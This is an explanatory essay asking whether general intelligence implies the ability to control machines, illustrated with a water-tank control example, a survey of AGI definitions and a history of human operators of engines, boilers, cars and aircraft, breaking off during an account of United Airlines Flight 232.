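# Does general intelligence entail general-purpose control of physical and technical systems?

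## What does it mean to say that general intelligence entails control of machines?

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn and solve problems in many different fields. People have it to some degree, and companies such as OpenAI aim to build software that has it, called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People also operate a wide range of machines that did not exist when human brains evolved, such as boilers, aircraft and lorries. Some infer from this that any generally intelligent agent, human or not, must be able to control almost any machine.

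People have flown faster than a peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and gone deeper than a sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface, inside metal shells they designed themselves. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example to argue that versatile minds, not special instincts, made these feats possible. The example makes it intuitive that general intelligence entails control of machines, but whether this follows depends a good deal on what "control" and "entails" mean. Both words have several meanings, and the example of a simple machine is enough to distinguish them.

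### A tank with a hand valve

Take a water tank with a surface of 2 square metres. Households draw off 0.5 cubic metres a minute at the bottom, and an inlet valve with a hand wheel lets in 0.4. The tank therefore loses 0.1 cubic metres a minute net, and since 0.1 divided by 2 is 0.05, the level falls 5 centimetres a minute. The general rule is

rate of change of level = (inflow − outflow) ÷ surface

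and engineers would call it the tank's *dynamics*: the rule by which a machine's state changes over time in response to what anyone or anything does to it. Their word for the machine or process under control is the *plant*, whether it is a tank, an aircraft or a robot arm. Whatever chooses the inputs to the plant is the *controller*. Here that is a person.

Suppose she comes back from a break and finds the water 10 centimetres below the mark. Opening the valve to 0.5 would stop the fall but leave the level low. So she opens it to 0.55, which raises the water 2.5 centimetres a minute, waits four minutes, reads the gauge again and turns the wheel back to 0.5. In the US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training module for nuclear facilities, the same work has four parts: measurement, comparison with the desired value, computation and correction. Choosing inputs from measurements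 in this way is *feedback control*. If she had worked out one valve setting in the morning and gone home, the control would have been *open-loop*. (The labels slip a little between sources. The teaching slides *Basic Process Control* (2003) file all manual control under "open loop", because there the person takes the controller's place. An operator who watches the gauge and acts on it closes the loop all the same.)

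Control like this does not require a mind. The Department of Energy also describes a tank in which a float rises and falls with the water and moves the valve through a lever on a fulcrum, with the lever as the whole controller. So controlling a plant is not a sign of intelligence, and the claim at issue is only that intelligence entails control.

The job gets harder if the valve is at the head of an open channel, so that water takes a minute to reach the tank. This is a *delay*, the time between a change in the plant and the moment the controller's response takes effect. If she waits until the level reaches the mark to open the valve, the level drops another 5 centimetres before the water arrives. She has to act on where the level will be. Åström and Murray (2006) note in their control textbook, *Feedback Systems*, that even a good household thermostat anticipates like this, switching the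 heater off before the room reaches its set temperature.

Next, somebody downstream turns on a hose that takes an extra 0.04 cubic metres a minute. This is a *disturbance*, an influence on the plant that the controller did not choose. The level falls 2 centimetres a minute, and would fall 1.2 metres in an hour if nobody corrected it. An operator with a gauge can correct for the hose without knowing it exists, which is much of the reason for using feedback.

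Instability is the least intuitive of the three. Suppose the hose is off again and the tank is in balance but 10 centimetres low. Once a minute the operator reads the gap and sets the valve to whatever flow would close it in one minute. This rule corrects the level within a minute if there is no delay, but it follows from the dynamics above that a delay makes it go wrong. The figures are centimetres above (+) or below (−) the mark.

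| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay 1 minute, corrects half the gap | −10 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Delay 1 minute, corrects the whole gap | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Delay 2 minutes, corrects the whole gap | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +20 | +10 | −10 | −30 |

The rows match the three kinds of oscillation in the Department of Energy module: swings that die away, swings that stay the same size and swings that grow until the valve hits its limits. Åström and Murray call a loop *stable* if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. The operator in the last row knows the arithmetic of the tank and reads the gauge correctly every time, and her only mistake is that she doesn't allow for water that is already on its way.

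The tank's level stays constant whenever inflow equals outflow, so the tank itself is not the source of the trouble. An *unstable plant* moves ever further from its target if nobody corrects it. According to Åström and Murray, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was unstable in this way, and the pilot had to keep correcting it throughout the flight. If a tank's errors doubled every minute, a neglected error of 1 centimetre would pass 10 metres in ten minutes. A delay that is only a nuisance at an ordinary tank can make such a plant impossible for a person to control, and there are formal limits on what any controller could do with it.

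### Operating, learning, designing, supervising

"She can control the tank" could describe four different abilities.

The claim might mean that a generally intelligent person can operate an unfamiliar machine at once. Given the same gauge, wheel and target as a trained operator, she would hold the level without any practice. Engineers and psychologists would call this *direct control*, meaning that she chooses each low-level input herself while the plant runs. One could test this form of the claim by giving an agent machines it has never encountered and scoring only its first attempts.

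The claim could also mean that she can learn to operate the machine. This concedes a lot, because the result then depends on how much practice she gets, who teaches her and how much harm her mistakes do. She can operate the tank badly for half an hour and try again, but a mistake with an aircraft may leave no second chance. A fair test would set limits on time and failures in advance, then measure both whether she improves and where she levels off.

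Or she could design a controller, such as the float and lever, and leave the direct control to that. She can do the design beforehand, at any speed, with paper, simulations and colleagues, so she can succeed with a plant far too fast to control by hand. *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (2018) treats roughly this as the whole purpose of general intelligence. On that account, a general intelligence finds a workable solution and, where it needs an efficient one, builds a specialised system; it can beat a specialist only by making a better one. The "engineering AGI" in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) has a similar job. It does expert reasoning and design for physical systems, and it may use simulation tools. Good evidence of this ability would be a device that works on the real plant without anyone else having to finish it.

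Lastly, she could supervise a controller that already exists. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, strictly defines *supervisory control* as one or more people setting the initial conditions for a computer, adjusting it now and then and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the loop. The report divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result, and describes it as more intermittent than continuous and more cognitive than perceptual-motor. A general intelligence seems well suited to such work, but intervening can require controlling the process directly. The Department of Energy module requires an operator who can run the process manually if the automatic system fails, so supervision in the full sense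 includes some direct control, which is needed when the plant is already malfunctioning. What the supervisor does when the float sticks is therefore better evidence of her ability than a period when nothing goes wrong.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone may run a tank well without knowing how to build a regulator for it, or build the regulator but run the tank badly. Yet in ordinary speech, people treat success at one as success at all of them. People do control nuclear reactors, but much of what they do is design and supervision. The same module explains that leaving every correction to the operator would be impractical or sometimes impossible, so most systems run automatically once conditions are normal.

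### How many machines, and how well

The claim also needs a scope. *General-purpose control* is the ability to control a wide range of unlike plants, including ones the agent has not met before. *Universal control* is much stronger. It is the ability to control every plant that at least one controller could control. Supporting a claim of general-purpose control requires a varied sample of machines, chosen by someone other than the agent's advocates, and the claim can survive some failures. A single machine that another controller can run and the agent cannot refutes a claim of universal control. A phrase like "almost any machine" can blur the two claims. The companion page with the falcon and the whale keeps them separate. It describes human intelligence as not universal and generality as a matter of degree, and it recommends assessing how much an agent learns rather than how much it already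 knows.

Whether an agent controls a machine also depends on how reliably it succeeds. An agent that fills the tank correctly once can control it in some sense, but nobody would leave it in charge of the town's water. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as setting plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieving them. How much reliability is enough depends on the machine. If an operator makes one adjustment a minute and gets 99 in 100 right, with each error independent of the last, her chance of getting through an hour without an error is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. This hardly matters at the tank, because the next reading shows the error and there is time to correct it, but the same error rate could be fatal in an unstable aircraft near the ground. An agent's accuracy on single decisions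 is therefore not enough to establish whether it should be trusted with a particular machine.

Combining the four abilities, two scopes and two standards gives sixteen claims. At one extreme is the claim that a generally intelligent agent can sometimes supervise many kinds of machine. At the other is the claim that it can operate every controllable machine, at once and reliably. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, so an argument for the first doesn't establish the second.

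### What "entails" could mean

On the weakest reading, general intelligence only correlates with control, which falls short of entailment. Within some group of agents, the more intelligent ones tend to be better controllers. Researchers could test this by measuring both abilities in the same people, or the same set of AI models, and checking whether the scores rise together. A correlation of 0.5, which psychologists would regard as substantial, leaves three quarters of the variation in control skill unexplained, so it is compatible with many intelligent people being poor operators. A correlation also describes only the group in which it was measured. People have similar hands, eyes and reaction times, and a pattern among them need not hold for an agent that has none of these.

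*Necessity in practice* is a stronger claim. It holds that anything intelligent enough would be able to control machines because of how intelligence and machines work, even if the definition of general intelligence does not mention machines. Similarly, everyone who reads fluently can learn to use a bus timetable, although that is not part of the definition of fluent reading. Supporting the claim would require an explanation of why whatever makes an agent good at learning in general is also enough for holding a level or flying an aircraft. It would also require evidence from agents that could have contradicted the claim but did not. The claim would be much weaker if an agent that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, with working sensors and actuators and a fair chance to practise, still could not do what another controller can.

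The word "fair" is a problem because it leaves open which failures count against the claim. Defenders can reasonably excuse an agent that has no gauge to read or no way to turn the valve. They may also want to excuse one that thinks too slowly for the plant or had too few attempts. Unless they settle the excuses before the agent is tested, no failure can ever count. But if they excuse slowness in advance, the claim covers only plants slow enough for the agent in question, which may be far fewer than "almost any machine".

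The strongest reading is *conceptual entailment*, on which control is part of what "general intelligence" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), for example, defines intelligence as a technical means of controlling a system's behaviour so that the system survives adversity, stays within its limits and keeps delivering value. Under this definition, intelligence without any control is a contradiction. But the definition only requires control of *a* system, so an intelligent agent need not be able to control a second machine, let alone every machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, uses a separate term, "Physical AGI", for the ability to act across tasks, environments and bodies without redesign, which would be a little odd if "AGI" already covered that ability.

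The evidence for a conceptual claim is how people define and use the term, not experiments with water tanks or aircraft. For example, it matters whether competent speakers find "she is generally intelligent but could never learn to keep a tank's water level steady" false by definition or merely surprising. Anyone can also settle the matter by writing control into the definition. But then they have to show that a system controls machines before calling it generally intelligent, so they can no longer use its general intelligence to predict that it will.

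## Do accepted definitions of general intelligence include controlling machines?

Researchers use "general intelligence" in several senses, and only some of them include controlling a machine. A definition includes it if an agent must be able to control at least one machine to meet that definition. Some version of the claim that general intelligence entails control of machines is then true by definition, but under the other definitions the claim needs evidence.

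### Work on command

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, give the definition in which control matters most. They imagine a system assembling a product X. Someone tells it to stop at once and start making Y, and gives it a specification, a list of defects and kinds of waste to avoid, and "most of your old and a few new effectors", which are the parts with which a system acts on the world, such as grippers or valves. A system that can respond immediately performs what they call *work on command*. More generally, it can respond at any time to a change in its task or surroundings, accept new constraints as well as new goals, and reuse what it knows from earlier tasks with little effort.

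They call this *second-order automation engineering*. Ordinary automation engineering couples a physical process, such as a chemical plant or an assembly line, to a computational model that can predict and control it. For the water tank, an engineer might write down the equation for the level, choose a rule for the valve and program a computer to apply it. She might instead train a neural network on operating records, which avoids the need for an equation but still takes expertise in preparing the data. If the owner later replaces the valve with a pump, she has to rework the model, and the tank may be out of service in the meantime. Second-order automation engineering automates this rework, so that the control system reconfigures itself when the goal or the equipment changes. The system has to do this while running, meet real-time deadlines, and build on what it already knows without getting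 worse at old tasks as it learns new ones.

Control is central here because Steunebrink and colleagues regard intelligent machines as tools for automation, and generality as a measure of how useful those tools will be. In their account, the system's knowledge of causes is meant to produce plans and control signals. The system designs its own next controller and runs it before the deadline, which few human operators could do.

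The definition less clearly supports an inference from intelligence to control. Steunebrink and colleagues first describe general intelligence as a necessary property of a system that works on command and also meets other conditions, such as respecting safety constraints. On this description, any such system is intelligent, but an intelligent agent may be unable to control anything. They then call generality of intelligence "synonymous with the degree to which 'Work on Command' is possible". This does support the inference, because any agent with some generality can then switch tasks on command to some degree.

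The degree may be small, however. The system in the example keeps most of its old effectors, and Steunebrink and colleagues accept that limited computing power, sensors and effectors restrict what any system can do. Even if the two terms are synonymous, a generally intelligent agent need not be able to run an arbitrary unfamiliar machine. The definition is also far from standard. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training cannot meet it, so anyone who calls such a network generally intelligent is using the term in another sense.

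### Whatever a person can do

A definition can also include control by comparing machines with people. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) start from the air traffic control job of keeping arriving aircraft flowing efficiently and a minimum distance apart. They reason that people do this job and an AGI could in principle learn anything a human can, so an AGI must have whatever the job requires of a machine. Their requirements include learning from rewards, examples and teachers, adding new tasks to old ones, and notifying a human when confidence is low. The system should also adapt almost instantly if someone changes the minimum distance, which is close to doing work on command.

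The argument depends on whether "anything a human can" includes operating machines. If it does, a general intelligence can by definition learn to operate every machine that people can learn to operate. This does not mean the system could operate one without learning first, or that it could operate machines that no person can. The example is also an easy case for the claim, because the controller directs the pilots who fly the aircraft, which is closer to supervision than to direct control.

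Other definitions with a human standard vary in how clearly they include controlling machines. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) collects nine definitions, tests and related proposals. Its oldest definition of "artificial general intelligence", from a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, requires systems to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This surely includes operating industrial machinery and vehicles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposes five tasks, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. This requires a robot and presumably control of unfamiliar hobs and ovens, but these are a narrow range of machines.

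It is less clear whether OpenAI's 2018 charter includes controlling machines. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If physical work makes up less than half of economically valuable work, a system could fail at all of it and still qualify. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but that seems weak evidence of what it meant three years earlier.

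### Cognitive tasks only

Morris and colleagues rank AI systems by performance and generality, and count a system as general if it can do a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. A "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The researchers suggest that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. One of their reasons is that most existing definitions focus on cognitive tasks, which is relevant to what the term means. They also mention that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities, but this is a weaker reason, since AI could lag at something that is part of intelligence.

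It is unclear which control tasks "non-physical" excludes. A control room operator reads numbers on a screen and types in valve settings, and a language model connected to the same screen would not need a body. The task could count as non-physical because the operator only handles symbols, or as physical because the settings change how water moves. By physical tasks, Morris and colleagues mostly mean ones that need a robotic body, which would make the operator's task cognitive. But a Competent AGI only has to do well at *most* cognitive tasks, so a system could fail at every control room task and still qualify.

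*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". An AI is scored on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and only a score of 100% signifies AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities based on test results. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or actuators. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and they note that this includes physical tasks, "unlike AGI".

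However, skill at control lies in deciding what the actuators should do. The operator who made the tank's level swing ever further had a working valve and an accurate gauge, and only her decisions were at fault. A test could therefore leave out muscles and touch and still measure control. Hendrycks and colleagues do measure a little of it. Their tenth ability, speed, includes reaction times and "pointer fluency", with a task of drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Anyone who watches the pointer and corrects its path is using feedback control. By their definition, an AGI needs the full score, so it must be able to control a mouse pointer, but a pointer is among the easiest systems to control.

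Google DeepMind's more recent framework goes some way towards including control. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who again include Morris, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. One of these, generation, covers a system's outputs, including speech, text, bodily movements and the operation of a computer. But producing a movement is only part of a control loop, and the movement has to come in time. Burnell and colleagues treat response speed as something to measure alongside the faculties, partly because it depends on hardware. Their example is a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly.

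Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools. A good score at control might then reflect a tool rather than the language model, since a system with an autopilot could fly well even if its language model could not. They acknowledge this difficulty and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks make the most explicit case for leaving out motor ability in a 2026 *Nature* commentary, where they argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they do not require universality, because even people lack some abilities of other species, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms. They don't require a body either. A reader's comment on the post *Is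 Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their conclusion: "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence." They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

Will Conner, the reader who quotes the passage, thinks this misses the point of requiring a body. As he understands it, many who require one care that an intelligent system receives feedback from its environment and responds adaptively. Daniel Story, another reader, notes that Chen and colleagues begin by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can. He considers motor control a core human cognitive ability, so he finds it odd that they call requiring it anthropocentric.

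Conner's objection seems right about Hawking. Hawking could not have turned a hand wheel, but he used a device to speak, which takes some control of a machine. His case shows that intelligence doesn't depend on muscles, but tells us little about whether it depends on control. The alien is a better example. One could test its control by sending it gauge readings by radio and seeing whether the valve settings it sends back keep the tank's level steady. People would call the alien intelligent before anyone ran this test, which suggests that control is not part of what they mean by the word, though they might still predict that the alien would pass.

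### A score over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter don't list abilities at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express it as a formula:

Υ(π) = sum over every μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
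- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward on the same basis.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, which is between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
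- Υ(π) is the weighted total, the agent's universal intelligence.

This definition includes controlling machines. Legg and Hutter remark that their set-up is also the controller-plant framework of control theory under different names. The tank becomes an environment if the gauge readings are observations, the valve settings are actions, and the operator earns a reward of 1/2 for a correct level in the first minute, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The sum could include any plant that a computer can model.

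But the score is a sum, so an agent can make up for failure in one environment with success in others. Suppose there are only three environments: the tank, an unstable aircraft, and a game that rewards pressing two buttons in turn. The complexities are invented and far too low to be realistic.

| | Button game (2 bits, weight 0.25) | Tank (3 bits, weight 0.125) | Aircraft (8 bits, weight 0.0039) | Weighted total |
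|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.379 |
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.341 |

Agent A gets 99% of the possible total despite earning nothing with the aircraft. Agent B scores lower, although it flies perfectly and does well at everything else. The aircraft would matter even less with realistic complexities, since an environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10^(−31). *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure because almost all environments are more complex than 100 bits, but the simpler ones determine almost the whole score.

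The ranking also depends on the reference computer. If the aircraft took only 2 bits to describe on a different reference computer, Agent B would score higher, 0.59 to 0.38. Legg and Hutter expect description lengths to differ little between reasonable reference computers, but a difference of only six bits would be enough to reverse the ranking here.

They could reply that no real agent would look like Agent A. To do well in a huge number of simple environments, an agent presumably needs a general way of learning, which should help with complex machines too. They do expect an agent with a very high score to perform reasonably well in many complex environments, though this is a weaker claim than expecting it to do so in all of them. The reply is plausible, but it argues only that control follows in practice, and it needs evidence about how agents learn.

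The measure also omits time. The agent and the environment take turns, so the aircraft's state doesn't change while the agent thinks, and an agent can think for a week without lowering its score. An agent can therefore score highly and still be too slow to control any real aircraft. Steunebrink and colleagues, by contrast, include deadlines in their definition.

Even a perfectly intelligent choice can end in failure. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to one $10 note after another and hands it over whenever the player answers "yes", but on the thirteenth "yes" the player is shot. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the most intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Similarly, an ideal agent could fail because a machine had a hidden fault, while a less intelligent one survived by luck.

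The Legg-Hutter measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as an increase in an agent's hypothetical score on it, over all computable tasks or another very broad set. By this definition, an agent could progress by improving only at tasks that involve no machines.

### What the definitions settle

None of these definitions of general intelligence requires universal control. If generality means work on command, a modest version of the claim is true by definition: the agent can adapt to some changes of task and equipment. If the standard is human ability, including physical work, an AGI can by definition do the machine work people do, or learn to do it. Under the definitions by Morris, Hendrycks, Chen and their respective colleagues, and under Legg and Hutter's score, almost all of the claim remains an empirical question. Burnell and colleagues' framework includes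 motor outputs, but it is too open-ended to determine which machines an AGI must control.

Someone might expect an AI to be able to run a power station because it is an AGI. If by AGI they mean that it works on command, they must already have seen it adapt to new tasks and equipment, but a power station may be a bigger change than any it has handled. If they mean that it matches an educated adult at cognitive tasks, the definition alone doesn't support the prediction that it can run a power station.

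## What does the history of human operators show?

The evidence that intelligence brings control of machines comes mostly from people. When people can operate a boiler, for example, it also matters how long they trained, how they failed and how much of the work a mechanism did for them. These details differ a good deal from one machine to another.

### Engines and boilers

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, the first practical steam engine, pumped water out of mines. For each stroke, one valve let steam into a cylinder and closed, then another let in a jet of cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. In a popular story, a boy called Humphrey Potter worked these valves by hand until he got bored and tied them to the engine's moving beam with string.

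The story is probably garbled. It seems to come from the eighteenth-century lecturer John Theophilus Desaguliers, quoted in Grace's Guide's *Humphrey Potter*. He credits a boy of that name with adding a catch that raised the engine's speed from 6–10 strokes a minute to 15 or 16, and a marginal note gives the date as 1713. In his account, however, a float already opened the cold-water valve whenever the steam was strong enough, so the boy only improved a partly automatic mechanism. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Steam Engine* treats the tale as a legend and complains that no early writer gave Newcomen any credit for the valve gear. Two drawings that the Royal Society apparently saw in 1717 suggest that Newcomen invented it himself. If he did, the best-known example of a person working an engine's valves by hand is mainly an example of engine design.

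Automatic regulators are much older than steam power. Bennett's *A Brief History of Automatic Control* traces them to the water clocks of Ktesibios, around 270 BC. So people have long operated some parts of a machine while a mechanism regulated others, rather than controlling everything by hand until automation arrived.

Steam engines, for example, once needed an attendant to adjust the steam valve whenever the load changed, to keep the speed steady. James Watt automated this with a governor. The rough timeline in FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Automatic Control* dates the governor to 1782, although 1788 is the more usual date. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. If it speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull on a lever that partly closes the valve, and if it slows down, they drop and the valve opens again.

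Some governors made the engine's speed swing up and down, as the water level did when the tank operator ignored the delay. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, it became increasingly clear during the nineteenth century that feedback systems were prone to instability. James Clerk Maxwell published an analysis of governors in 1868, and Edward Routh in England and Adolf Hurwitz in Switzerland independently derived a test for whether a system would be stable. By Maxwell's time, engineers had been building governors for about eighty years, so they could evidently design a useful controller without a theory of why it sometimes failed.

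People controlled the fire and the water for longer. A stoker shovelled coal, adjusted the draught and watched the steam pressure and the water level. Conditions in a boiler change over minutes, so human reaction time hardly mattered. Stokers learned the work beside someone experienced, and railway firemen often spent years at it before they became drivers. But mistakes could be deadly. If the water fell below the top of the heated metal, the metal overheated and weakened, and the boiler could burst.

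Deaths from boiler explosions are a poor measure of how well people controlled boilers, because it is hard to know how much operators were to blame. More than 1,100 people died when the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, but the boat had a hastily patched boiler and was carrying several times its legal number of passengers. Another 58 died in 1905 when a boiler with a hidden crack exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Even a perfect stoker might not have prevented either disaster.

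An American law of 1852 required inspections of passenger steamboats and licences for their pilots and engineers. After the Brockton explosion, Massachusetts adopted rules for building boilers. The licensing requirement suggests that legislators were unwilling to trust a high-pressure boiler to someone whose only qualification was intelligence, though it doesn't prove that an unlicensed person would fail.

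### A gauge that first moves the wrong way

A boiler's water level can also mislead an attentive operator. In many boilers, water and steam separate in a drum, and the water there is full of steam bubbles. If a factory suddenly draws more steam, the pressure in the drum falls, the bubbles expand, and some of the hot water flashes into new ones. The level therefore rises, although the boiler is losing water faster. Engineers call this *swell*. When the factory draws less steam, the reverse happens and the level falls, which is called *shrink*. Adding cold feedwater can also cause shrink, because it condenses some of the bubbles.

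Suppose a boiler is in balance until demand for steam rises, and the extra steam then uses enough water to lower the level by 2 centimetres a minute. In the first minute, the bubbles also raise the level by 8 centimetres, and their effect stays the same while demand is high. One operator leaves the feedwater alone. Another sees a high level after a minute and cuts the feedwater, which lowers the level by a further 3 centimetres a minute. The figures are invented. Levels are in centimetres above (+) or below (−) the mark.

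| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge, feedwater left alone | 0 | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Gauge, feedwater cut after minute 1 | 0 | +6 | +1 | −4 | −9 | −14 |
| Same boiler without the extra bubbles | 0 | −2 | −7 | −12 | −17 | −22 |

The second operator's response would have been sensible for an ordinary tank, but it was the opposite of what the boiler needed. If the factory's demand drops back at minute 5, the extra bubbles disappear and the gauge falls to −22, which may be low enough to expose hot metal. An operator can also make the reverse mistake by treating the low reading after a drop in demand as a real shortage and overfilling the drum, which sends water down the steam pipe.

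An operator can avoid the error by comparing how much steam leaves with how much water enters, rather than relying on the water level alone. This requires two more gauges and knowing why they matter. Automatic boiler controllers commonly combine the same three measurements. Intelligent operators can therefore overcome the error, but mostly with somebody's explanation or a better instrument. Skill with simpler tanks would make the error more likely.

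### Valves in process plants

Operators at oil refineries and chemical works faced the stoker's problem many times over. Before automatic controllers became common, they read the gauges and turned the valves by hand. The FAMU-FSU timeline roughly dates the common use of pneumatic control, in which air pressure carries the signals and moves the valves, from the 1880s to the 1970s. It dates electronic control from the 1960s and digital control from the 1980s. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) describes computers influencing process control as early as the 1950s and 1960s.

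The usual controller has separate terms for the present error, the error that has built up over time and how fast the error is changing. Nicolas Minorsky analysed a rule of this form for steering ships in 1922, after watching how helmsmen steer. A good helmsman eases the rudder before the ship reaches its course and holds a little rudder against a steady wind, and Minorsky put both habits into an equation.

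The same device could then run a furnace or a distillation column, but somebody had to choose how strongly each term acted. Bennett (1993) explains in *Development of the PID controller* that this was a weakness, because engineers had no established method for adjusting a controller on site. The Taylor Instrument Companies investigated the problem at length, which led to two papers by J. G. Ziegler and his colleague Nathaniel Nichols in the 1940s. In one of their methods, the engineer turns off two of the terms and increases the strength of the first until the process swings steadily. The engineer then calculates the settings for all three terms from that strength and the period of the swing.

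With such rules, people no longer had to get a feel for each process by turning its valve. They could disturb the process briefly, take two measurements and let the device control it. This is strong evidence that people can design controllers for very different plants, though they still had to tune each controller separately.

### Cars

Driving is the best evidence that ordinary people can learn direct control of a fast machine. About nine in ten American adults have a driving licence. The British government's driving agency has long estimated that the average learner has about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. In that time, people with no special talent learn to steer a car weighing a tonne or more past other traffic at 60 miles an hour.

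New drivers are much less reliable than experienced ones, however. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Part of the difference is due to youth, since teenagers take more risks and carry more teenage passengers. But crash rates fall fastest in the first months after people start driving alone, when they have hardly aged, so inexperience must explain some of it, and people must still be learning to drive after they pass the test.

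A driver who has learned in one car can usually take over another within minutes. Manufacturers have made this easy by giving almost every car a steering wheel and the same arrangement of pedals, so it is not clear evidence of general-purpose control. The Ford Model T had a throttle lever beside the steering wheel, and its middle pedal engaged reverse. A good modern driver might press that pedal to brake, and would need a lesson before driving the car in traffic. Driving a heavy lorry or a motorcycle still usually requires a separate licence.

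Engineers have also automated parts of driving. Automatic gearboxes went on sale around 1940 and cruise control in 1958, and later anti-lock systems could pump the brakes faster than a driver's foot can. Statistics on how well people drive modern cars therefore measure the driver and these devices together.

### Aircraft

Nobody could teach the Wright brothers to fly their unstable aeroplane. They prepared with kites and then with gliders, making hundreds of glides in the autumn of 1902 alone. Even so, on his first attempt in the powered Flyer, on 14 December 1903, Wilbur raised the nose too far, stalled and came down after about three and a half seconds. The brothers made four flights three days later. The longest lasted 59 seconds and ended when the aircraft, which had been pitching up and down, darted into the ground.

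The Wrights practised for another two years, but they also added weight at the front of the machine and enlarged the elevator, the surface that controls pitch. In October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better pilots rather than a better aeroplane. Later designers made most aircraft stable enough to recover from small disturbances by themselves, so the typical pilot has an easier job than the Wrights did.

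Automation came early to aviation. In June 1914, ten and a half years after the first powered flight, Lawrence Sperry flew past judges near Paris with his hands off the controls while his mechanic walked out along a wing. The mechanic's weight should have tipped the aircraft over, but gyroscopes sensed the tilt and a stabiliser developed by Sperry's father's company corrected it. On long airline flights, autopilots now handle much of the direct control while the pilots supervise, and some pilots who seldom fly by hand lose skill.

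Becoming a pilot takes longer than learning to drive. In the United States, a private licence usually requires at least 40 hours of flying, and a full airline transport licence normally requires 1,500. An airline captain also needs a *type rating*, a qualification to fly a particular model. The US requires one for any jet and for any aircraft above 12,500 pounds, although close relatives such as the Boeing 757 and 767 can share one. Experienced pilots usually earn a new rating in weeks, so much of their skill must transfer. Yet regulators do not let even pilots with decades of experience carry passengers in an unfamiliar airliner on that skill alone. Handling is only part of the training for a type rating, much of which covers the aircraft's systems, its limits and what to do when something breaks.

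### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had to relearn how to fly their airliner in midair. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, which has an engine under each wing and a third in the tail, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board. At 3:16 p.m., a large disk in the tail engine broke apart, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) reconstructs what happened next.

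The autopilot had been on. The first officer could not control the aircraft, which was descending in a right turn, and the captain confirmed that it no longer responded to the controls. He reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings came level. From then on, the crew could steer only with the two wing engines.

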